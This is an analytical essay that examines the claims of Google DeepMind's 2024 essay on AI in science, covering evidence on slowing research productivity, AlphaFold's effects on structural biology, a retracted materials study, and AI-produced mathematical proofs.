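# Google DeepMind's "A new golden age of discovery": the essay's case for AI in science, tested

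## What the essay argues and what it rests on

*A new golden age of discovery* is an essay on science policy from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published in November 2024. It argues that artificial intelligence can ease the problems of scale and complexity that hold scientists back, and that governments should plan for this. Conor Griffin, Don Wallace, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli wrote it for people who make or influence science policy and funding decisions. They said that no country then had a comprehensive strategy for AI in science, and they hoped to inform one. The essay's four parts cover five opportunities, nine ingredients of a successful project, five risks and four policy ideas.

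The essay draws on more than two dozen interviews with experts, some from DeepMind's own science projects and some from outside. The acknowledgements list interviewees together with people who commented on the draft, so it is hard to judge the balance between insiders and outsiders among those interviewed. The authors acknowledge that they write from the vantage point of a private laboratory. Most of their examples are DeepMind systems, and they often rely on DeepMind's own account of how well those systems work. That is a reason to check the argument against outside evidence, though not to dismiss it.

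In the same month, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held the first AI for Science Forum in London. In the opening address, *A new era of discovery*, Google's senior vice president for research, James Manyika, said that in some areas AI already condenses hundreds or even thousands of years of research into a few years, months or days, which is a bolder claim about speed than the essay makes.

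### The argument and its first premise

"A new golden age of discovery" argues that science is slowing down. Major advances still happen, but each one takes more scientists. The US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, while productivity growth in much of the world has slowed. Griffin and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to scale and complexity, because researchers have more literature to master and want to run harder experiments. They think deep learning, the method behind most current AI, suits both problems because it finds patterns in very large amounts of data. They therefore want governments to speed up scientists' use of AI, and also to steer it, since some early uses produced little.

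As the literature grows, researchers must learn more before they can add anything new to their field, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. The essay uses it to explain why transformative discoveries increasingly come from older researchers at elite universities, and why individuals and small teams write a shrinking share of papers.

The standard source for the claim that each advance takes more researchers is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat the growth of any output as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they can calculate productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. The magazine Asterisk goes through their cases. The density of transistors on computer chips has grown by a steady 35% a year, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so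 research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7% a year. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement that, measured this way, constant research effort does not yield constant results.

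The method measures new ideas only by the growth that follows. If firms invent better seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate, and the method records a fall in research productivity. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used 45 years of data on US firms to separate invention from growth. Patents per unit of research input rose, but the growth firms achieved, adjusted for their patents, weakened. According to Asterisk, a surge in trivial patents doesn't explain the result. Fort's team also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and found that firms now produce three times as many per research dollar as in 1977. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, similarly found that returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, though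 new technologies also seem to go out of date faster.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas and capture little of basic science. Still, this objection seriously weakens one part of the essay. If the delay comes between invention and market, faster discovery will do less for productivity growth than the essay's opening pages suggest. The objection does not weaken the essay's narrower point that research itself has become more laborious.

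### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In a passage on creativity the authors add that the share of disruptive ideas "seems to be declining". The best-known evidence for this comes from Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index, which runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). The idea is that after a disruptive paper, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it was built on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and something in its reference list, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

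CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which also led to a Nobel Prize but built on established theorems, scores −0.22. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers barely changed over that period, even though the body of research grew far larger.

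Under this formula, a paper with no recorded references can have no B and no R, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues based their critique, published in *Nature* in August 2026, on this problem. According to The Economist, the original analysis contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with the maximum score, most of them with no recorded references. The critics checked a random hundred of each and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older work, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, the research leader Vincent Ginis said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The paper's title makes the weaker claim that dataset artefacts "can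 partially drive" the decline.

The original team replied in the same issue. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of that reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) used the critics' preferred database, dropped every paper without references and still found that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also challenged the critics' data, reporting that a fifth of the sample they could match was not research and included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the hundred papers the critics had checked, 48 also appear in the Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study, and 45 of those have their references properly recorded there. The critics answer that they reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that their result holds, but Funk told The Economist that they had done the reconstruction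 improperly.

The two sides disagree partly about the size of the decline, and here Park and colleagues concede more than the tone of their reply suggests. Using the critics' statistical model and the original data, they get a fall of 0.082 for papers, which they point out is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But it is only between a sixth and a quarter of the raw falls they had reported for the social and physical sciences, though the comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Both sides can be right, since most of the famous drop may be an artefact even though a smaller, statistically solid decline remains.

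Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a different problem in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite something on an earlier paper's list by chance, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if science has not become less disruptive. In their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. By contrast, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. But Park, Leahey and Funk wrote it with two others, and many of the 105 studies apply similar indices to overlapping databases, so the number overstates how much independent evidence there is. Studies that don't use citations are stronger evidence. One team analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about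 a quarter of its peak by 2010.

A modest decline therefore seems likely, though much of it may have happened long ago. Park and colleagues found the steepest falls early in their period, and a gentler one since about 1980 in the life and physical sciences. They also found that papers in fields with a larger stock of earlier papers were more disruptive, other things equal, which fits poorly with the burden of knowledge, although for patents the relation ran the other way. Low disruption was associated with narrow reading, that is, with citing less varied work, older work and one's own work. On that account, an AI tool would help if it widened what researchers read, but not if it summarised the same famous papers for everyone.

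The case for AI doesn't depend on a slowdown in science, because a method that does a year's work in a day is worth having anyway. A slowdown would make the case more urgent, but the evidence for one is more mixed than the essay suggests.

### Five opportunities

Griffin and colleagues identify five areas where scale or complexity holds scientists up. One is knowledge, where the bottleneck is the scientific literature. DeepMind researchers used Gemini, Google's large language model (a system trained on text to read and write it), to find the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 and extract specific data from them within a day. Another is data, where the problem is scarcity and poor labelling. For example, at least a third of microbial proteins lack a reliable description of what they do, and public databases now list functions predicted by an AI model.

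Experiments are often slow, expensive or infeasible. The international fusion reactor ITER has been under construction since 2013 and will not start plasma experiments before the mid-2030s. DeepMind and a Swiss university used a simulated reactor to train an AI system to control the shape of the plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion happens. The authors expect such simulations mostly to guide physical experiments rather than replace them. The fourth opportunity is to model systems with too many interacting parts for equations to capture fully, such as the weather or an economy. In 2023 DeepMind released a model that learned from data to forecast the weather up to ten days ahead, and the authors report that it was faster and more accurate than traditional methods.

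The last opportunity, solutions, covers problems with too many possible answers to try them all. Proteins, for example, are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a chain of 400 has 20^400 possible sequences, or roughly 10^520. A machine that had tested a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. No increase in computing power makes exhaustive search feasible, so a designer needs some way of guessing where the good sequences lie.

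The number makes the task sound more hopeless than it is, because a designer needs one sequence that works, and many sequences may work. Another DeepMind system gives a sense of this. AlphaMissense, which builds on the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, deals with missense variants, single-letter changes in DNA that swap one amino acid for another. The average person carries more than 9,000 of them. Most do no harm, but some cause diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and laboratory tests of their effects often cover only one protein at a time. A chart by Griffin and colleagues shows how the model sorted all 71 million possible human variants:

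| | Share | Number (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely benign | 57% | 40 million |
| Likely pathogenic (disease-causing) | 32% | 23 million |
| Uncertain | 11% | 8 million |
| Confirmed by human experts | 0.1% | 71,000 |

The last row is a separate count that overlaps with the others. It is consistent with *AlphaMissenseR*, which reports that more than 80,000 variants have a clinically validated classification in the public database ClinVar.

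According to the essay, AlphaMissense classifies 89% of variants. This is the share for which the model gave an answer other than "uncertain", not its accuracy. Inside Precision Medicine reports that DeepMind set the thresholds to give 90% precision on a database of known disease variants, so they allow for some error. In an independent check, *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants*, doctors compared the model's classifications with their own assessments of patients with neuromuscular disorders. Of 45 variants that the doctors judged pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the model's classification matched theirs for 31, was ambiguous for 10 and was benign for 4. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model works as a way to decide which variants to test first, as the essay proposes. It also suggests that a laboratory that never tested the "likely benign" variants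 would miss some causes of disease.

### Nine ingredients

The second part of the essay lists nine ingredients that a project needs: problem selection, evaluation, computing power, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships, and safety and responsibility. The essay calls this list a production function, which is economists' term for an equation relating inputs to output, but it gives no equation or weights. The list draws largely on lessons from people whose projects succeeded, so it can't show how many failed projects had the same ingredients.

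The essay's most distinctive advice is about choosing a problem. DeepMind looks for problems whose solution would open up whole branches of further research, and then asks whether they suit AI. A problem suits AI if it has a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success, as protein design does. Even a suitable problem may have to wait for the necessary tools or data. The fusion project became possible when a new learning algorithm and a fast, accurate simulator arrived at about the same time, and the simulator made up for a shortage of data. A problem can also be too hard, leaving the team with no intermediate results to learn from.

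A clear measure of success is harder to find than it sounds, as the weather model shows. The team first improved the model against a few key variables, such as surface temperature, then evaluated it on more than 1,300 metrics based on the scorecard of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Even that many metrics can mislead, because of what forecasters call the double penalty.

Suppose 10 millimetres of rain falls on one district and none on its neighbour, and a metric adds up each forecast's squared errors. A sharp forecast that puts the whole storm in the wrong district is 10 millimetres out in both places, so its total error is 100 + 100 = 200. A blurry forecast of 5 millimetres in both districts has an error of 25 + 25 = 50, and a forecast of no rain has an error of 100. The sharp forecast does worst, even though it is the only one that predicts a storm. A model trained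 to do well on such a metric learns to blur its predictions, so the team also tested the model on tasks that people care about, such as predicting the track of a cyclone.

"A new golden age of discovery" presents CASP as a model for other fields. In this competition, held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, so they can't tune their models to the answers. Few fields have anything like it, and the essay concedes that it would be hard to copy quickly.

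### The claim of net benefit

The third part of the essay takes up risks to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment, all of which policy papers and surveys of scientists often raise. Griffin and colleagues claim that AI will ultimately do more good than harm in all five areas. The first three concern how scientists work, and the best evidence on them comes from studies of scientists who use AI. The last two concern science's place in the wider world, and Griffin and colleagues give too little evidence on them to justify their confidence.

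The essay acknowledges that science is already unequal. Women make up 33% of scientists, genetic studies rely heavily on people of European ancestry, and the AI workforce is less representative than that of many other disciplines. The authors hope that free or cheap AI tools will let more people study neglected problems, as the release of satellite data did, and that models trained on broader data will be less biased. In support of the second hope, they mention early models trained on protein structures and on genetic variants from several species, which predict who is at high risk of disease with smaller gaps between population groups.

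This shows that improvement is possible, but not that it will outweigh the harm. Users in more than 190 countries have opened DeepMind's protein database, but that count doesn't show how use is divided between rich and poor countries. AlphaMissense was trained partly on how often variants occur in human populations, and a model trained that way may be less reliable for groups whose genomes researchers have seldom sequenced. The essay names this general risk but doesn't report a test of it on AlphaMissense. It does say that a good outcome will probably be harder to reach on equity than elsewhere, and that it depends on long-term investment in training and infrastructure, which makes the claim of net benefit conditional.

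The environmental claim rests on an outdated estimate. "A new golden age of discovery" cites a 2021 figure that puts cloud and hyperscale (very large) data centres at "just 0.1-0.2%" of global emissions. The figure was already three years old when the essay used it, and it predates both the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the wave of data-centre construction that followed, so it is a poor guide to emissions in 2026. The essay does warn that the figure may rise, potentially by a lot, and that no comprehensive estimate of AI's direct emissions exists.

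They also report, from DeepMind's internal analysis, that determining the structures of fewer than ten proteins in the laboratory takes about as much energy as one full training run of AlphaFold 2. That comparison leaves out the energy used in earlier attempts and in running the model afterward. More importantly, using less energy per result does not mean lower emissions overall. Elsewhere they argue that cheaper science will raise the demand for science, which they call practically limitless. If so, total energy use could rise even as each result takes less energy.

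The case therefore rests mostly on indirect effects, which the authors expect to be much larger than the direct ones. They list three opportunities to reduce emissions: more efficient chips and algorithms, faster progress on renewable energy, and better preparation for extreme weather. The last may save lives, but it doesn't cut emissions. The first two are plausible but mostly still to come. The essay's closest example to a measured saving involves condensation trails, the clouds that aircraft leave in humid air and that add to aviation's warming effect. Manyika reported that Google and American Airlines used AI predictions to avoid these trails on 70 test flights and measured a 54% reduction. That is a real result, but the trial was small and doesn't establish the net effect of AI in science on emissions.

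## Studies of scientists who use AI: AlphaFold and a discredited materials study

The essay's most frequent example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, and several teams have since measured its effect on biology. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape has traditionally required an experiment. In x-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire x-rays at it and infer the shape from the pattern the rays make.

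AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many organisms and picks out positions that tend to change together, since these are often close to each other in the folded protein. This rules out most of the possible shapes. DeepMind trained the model on experimental structures, but the model performs nearly as well when it has no similar structure to use. It also gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

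The CASP competition scores predictions from 0 to 100, based roughly on the share of amino acids placed close enough to their measured positions. Its assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

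In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had put more than 200 million online for free. Griffin and colleagues contrast this with determining a structure experimentally, which can take years and cost about $100,000. That figure is realistic, since Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost at $100,000 to $300,000. They also note that a large high-throughput programme turned fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins into finished structures.

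The contrast still overstates the saving. At $100,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have spent, and by November 2024 users had viewed only about 7 million of them. A predicted structure is also not quite equivalent to an experimentally determined one. Hill and Stein cite an estimate, based on a comparison of about 100 proteins, that 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached.

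### What changed after the release

Hill and Stein tested whether AlphaFold's predictions had replaced experiments by examining the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers deposit experimental structures. After AlphaFold's release in July 2021, deposits continued at the same rate or slightly faster, and *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing them. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. Researchers also didn't move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

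Structural biologists changed how they work after AlphaFold, which counts against the explanation that they prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do, whether or not it is still worth the money. To turn x-ray data into a structure, most crystallographers start from the known structure of a similar protein, a shortcut called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the x-ray structures with no similar protein in the archive were solved this way. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, among structures without a close relative that were solved with the shortcut and had a reported starting model, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction. So the tool made one step easier, above all for unfamiliar proteins. The total number of structures didn't rise noticeably, perhaps because other steps, such as producing and crystallising the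 protein, still take as long as before.

To study AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected strongly with the change in a group that it affected little. A simple comparison of research before and after 2021 would mix AlphaFold's effect with the effects of everything else that happened in those years, including the pandemic. The strongly affected group here is proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold ("unsolved" proteins), for which a prediction provided new information. The comparison group is proteins that already had an experimental structure ("solved" proteins). The data cover about 570,000 proteins from an expert-curated database, and only 8% of them were solved.

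Solved proteins are the well-known ones, with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so it makes more sense to compare growth rates than numbers of papers. If U and S are the numbers of papers on unsolved and solved proteins,

effect = (U after / U before) ÷ (S after / S before) − 1.

For example, if papers on solved proteins rose by 10% and papers on unsolved ones by 32%, the effect would be 1.32 / 1.10 − 1 = 20%. This calculation is valid only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020.

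Hill and Stein found that, excluding papers that merely report a structure, research on unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. The average falls to 7–17% if they also count a protein as solved when a fairly similar one had a structure. One of the papers behind these numbers, from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, concerns fertilisation. The team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, led them to propose that Tmem81 forms a complex with two other sperm proteins, and experiments supported the idea.

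These percentages are relative, which limits what we can infer from them about the pace of science. Unsolved proteins are more than ten times as numerous as solved ones but had roughly a tenth as many papers each, so the two groups had attracted very roughly equal amounts of research. If each group accounted for 50 of every 100 papers, and researchers switched five papers from solved to unsolved proteins, the split would be 55 to 45. The study's method would then give a rise of 22%, which is one of its three main estimates, even though the total number of papers hadn't grown. So the result is good evidence that AlphaFold redirected basic research, but it doesn't show that biologists produced more of it.

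It is unclear how much of this switch AlphaFold caused. The 2024 figure implies that about eight papers in every hundred switched, but only about two in a hundred cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Those citations were about 50% more common in papers on unsolved proteins, which suggests AlphaFold played a part. Either many researchers used the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else also drew attention to these proteins. Hill and Stein separately compared very short proteins just above and below the minimum length for a prediction. Research on those with predictions grew much faster, but the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

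Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early-stage drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, and the number did not rise significantly for unsolved proteins. This is weak evidence that no shift occurred, because only 1% of the proteins had any such test on record, the margins of error are wide, and drug companies keep much of this work private.

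A US government programme estimates that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. So if there really was no rise, the reason isn't that every useful target already had a structure. Hill and Stein think it more likely that a protein's shape alone is not enough, because companies also need to know what the protein does in a disease before they will invest in it. Papers on the role of unsolved proteins in disease had increased sharply by 2024, so that knowledge may be coming. Drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, so it is too early to tell from these data whether society will soon feel the benefits, as the essay hopes.

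### Large gains for users, a flat total

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied researchers rather than proteins. They wrote it for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. DeepMind supported the work but did not control its methods or conclusions. Juan Mateos-Garcia, who co-wrote the essay, commented on the study, and both papers discussed above also thank him.

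The study uses citations to identify researchers who build on AlphaFold 2, and compares these users with other structural biologists. Users submitted 45–49% more experimental structures. Their publications rose much less, by 2.5% per researcher and 5.1% per laboratory, and the laboratory figure is only marginally significant. Most other recent advances in the field were associated with similar increases in publications, so this small gain may have little to do with AI in particular. One paper can report several structures, and most researchers also publish other work, which helps explain why publications rose less than structures.

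It is harder to see how users could deposit almost half as many structures again while the field's total stayed flat. An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 laboratories each deposit 10 structures a year, for a total of 1,000. Then 25 of them adopt AlphaFold and the other 75 don't:

| | Laboratories | Structures each, before | Structures each, after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 25 | 10 | 13 | 325 |
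| Others | 75 | 10 | 9 | 675 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Adopters now deposit 44% more structures than the others (13 / 9 = 1.44), although the field's total is unchanged. AlphaFold may have done nothing, if the 25 adopters were laboratories with new grants and better microscopes that were about to expand anyway. Or it may have helped them a great deal, and they took students, equipment time and promising proteins from the other 75. A real gain can also be too small to notice in the total if few laboratories share it. If only five laboratories had gone from 10 structures to 14.5 and the rest had not changed, the total would have risen by only about 2%.

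Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with researchers who had similar records, which removes some of this bias. They acknowledge that matching can't account for resources or plans missing from the data, and that they can't be certain whether the tool makes researchers productive or productive researchers choose the tool. Hill and Stein cite some direct evidence of selection from a study by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that this widened the citation gap between more-cited and less-cited researchers. The wider gap also counts against the hope that a free tool would by itself make science more equal. Some of the 45–49% is probably a real effect, given how many crystallographers now start from predictions, but nobody has shown how much.

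### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Griffin and colleagues mention a worry that scientists will crowd into the problems that suit AI best. A bibliometric study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans supports this worry, concluding that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow science's focus. AI works best where data are plentiful, so each researcher may gain by moving to a well-studied topic, even if science as a whole then covers less ground.

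AlphaFold could have narrowed or widened the range of proteins that biologists study. It was trained on proteins they had already chosen to work on, but it provides the most new information about those they had neglected. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that it widened the range. In 245,396 experimental structures, they found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. The change was concentrated in studies that cite AlphaFold and in proteins with high-confidence predictions, which makes a coincidence less likely. In 248,191 papers that use structural knowledge, they also found growing attention to genes without experimental structures and to little-studied human genes.

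Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion about experiments. They measured how much of each of about 530,000 proteins AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, then compared deposits of structures before and after the release. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and a larger share of them were of close relatives of solved proteins. Structures showing a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule became more common, while structures from new protein families became rarer.

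The 41% doesn't contradict the flat total, because it too is a comparison between proteins. The conflict with Sun and colleagues is harder to explain. They compare the years after 2021 with an earlier trend, whereas Mohnen and Gans remove anything that affected all proteins equally in a given year, so a general recovery of interest in novel proteins would appear only in Sun and colleagues' results. But Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among proteins with high-confidence predictions, where Mohnen and Gans should have found more first structures but didn't. The two teams may be measuring novelty differently. Settling this would require applying both measures to the same data.

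The evidence on basic research outside structure determination is more consistent. Sun and colleagues find, as do Hill and Stein, that biologists have paid more attention to neglected proteins since 2021. This doesn't refute Hao and his co-authors, whose claim is about AI tools in general. AlphaFold is unusual in that it predicts unsolved proteins about as confidently as solved ones. A tool that worked well only close to its training data would give researchers a reason to keep working on problems close to that data.

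Mohnen and Gans also worry about later AI models, which will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit now. The first structure from an unfamiliar protein family may be especially valuable for training, but the laboratory that produces it doesn't receive most of that value. If they are right, AlphaFold has made such experiments relatively less attractive, and funders would have reason to pay for them directly.

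### The discredited materials study

In November 2024, the month the essay came out, MIT economics student Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a randomised trial of an AI tool among 1,018 materials researchers at an unnamed American company. The paper claimed that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes, according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*.

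Acemoglu and Autor later came to doubt the paper and reported their concerns to MIT, which held a confidential review. On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal that was considering it. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings.

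MIT did not disclose the review's findings or say that the data were invented. The BS Detector argues that they probably were. Few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and one that did seemed unlikely to run such a trial and give the results to a first-year student. The paper also used a single scale of novelty for metal alloys, polymers and other materials, which makes little sense because new alloys and new polymers resemble older ones in different ways. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of real workplaces.

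The original PDF of the essay links to the paper three times. The clearest case is in the passage on partnerships, where Griffin and colleagues wrote that recent research had shown how important senior materials scientists were for judging whether materials proposed by an AI model were viable. The other two links seem to belong to a remark in the introduction that materials designed with AI are in development, and to a mention of new materials for batteries and solar panels. In May 2025 Griffin and colleagues removed the sentence on partnerships from the web version and added a note, in which they said they had missed the warning signs and called the episode a reminder to be "appropriately skeptical with big claims". They did not change the wording of the other two passages.

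Very little of the essay's argument depended on the study. Griffin and colleagues did not quote its figures or cite it in support of their policy proposals. Their point about expert judgement has other support in the same passage, such as the biologists at the Francis Crick Institute who tested DeepMind's protein designs in the laboratory. Losing the study weakened their remark about materials in development more, because the essay's other main example from materials science, a list of 380,000 candidate crystals, is based on simulations.

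The discrediting of the materials study weakened the wider case for AI in science more than it weakened the essay. A trial that gave researchers an AI tool at random would have avoided selection bias, because researchers would not have chosen whether to use it. The figures for AlphaFold users do not come from such a trial.

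## What AI systems have discovered, and the case against automating science

In 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that assistants built on language models contributed little beyond chores such as literature reviews, and that AI would need further breakthroughs in creativity and reasoning before it could form powerful hypotheses. They advised using AI to relieve bottlenecks rather than to automate what scientists already do well. They also expected demand for scientists to grow, because each advance raises new questions.

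The essay distinguishes three kinds of creativity. In interpolation, an AI system finds new ideas within its training data, for example by spotting anomalies in the results of a particle collider. In extrapolation, it reaches solutions outside that data. The essay's examples are an unexpected move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the "non-obvious constructions" of its mathematics systems. Invention means creating an entirely new theory or scientific system, "completely removed from its training data", such as general relativity or complex numbers. The authors said AI did not yet show this third kind of creativity.

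### Mathematics since 2024

The essay's main evidence of AI's mathematical ability was that two DeepMind systems had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In January 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI's ability at about the level of contest problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to deserving publication in a top journal.

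Larger results followed within months. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August, and in September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

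On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

AI therefore did original mathematics much sooner than the essay expected, but the essay's account of which problems suit AI held up well. A theorem has a vast number of possible proofs, there is plenty of written mathematics to learn from, and success is clearly defined. Lean also makes proofs easy to check. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code, yet the volunteers who maintain Lean's main library certified it in about a day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).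 They compared the theorem in the code with the library's own statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checkers.

When answers are easy to check, failed attempts also matter less. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of its 4,000 problems, but this hardly mattered because each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, by Leech and colleagues' estimate.

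The advice not to automate what scientists do well has fared worse. AI has been most successful at proving theorems, which mathematicians train for years to do, though people contributed to some of this work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

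It is too early to test the forecast about demand for scientists. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among mathematicians, one of whom warns that without adaptation there will be no more mathematics in 50 years. This is evidence of how mathematicians feel, but not of any change in employment. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Alex Davies, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for mathematics, says he can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide what to ask next. Mathematicians would then still have plenty to do, but nobody knows whether universities would pay as many people to do it.

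### Was the new construction an invention?

The best candidate for invention is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. According to the conjecture, if even a small share of the rules must fail, it can be extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold from one in which hardly any can. Under the usual assumptions about hard problems, this implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation.

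Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Proofs in this area often rely on codes that represent a possible solution so redundantly that a few spot checks reveal whether it is false. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes specialists normally use. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

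This is extrapolation by the essay's definitions, which include non-obvious constructions in that category. Subhash Khot had already posed the conjecture, and specialists already used codes for the job the new code does. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture also fits extrapolation because, as OpenAI explains, its key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant field.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio finds that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That suggests new connections more than a new type of mathematics, but the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to be sure.

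The essay's standard for invention may also be too strict. Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier, and complex numbers came out of attempts to solve cubic equations, so neither was completely removed from earlier work. A more practical test is whether other researchers adopt an idea for purposes its creator didn't intend. The new code might pass that test, but two months is too short to tell.

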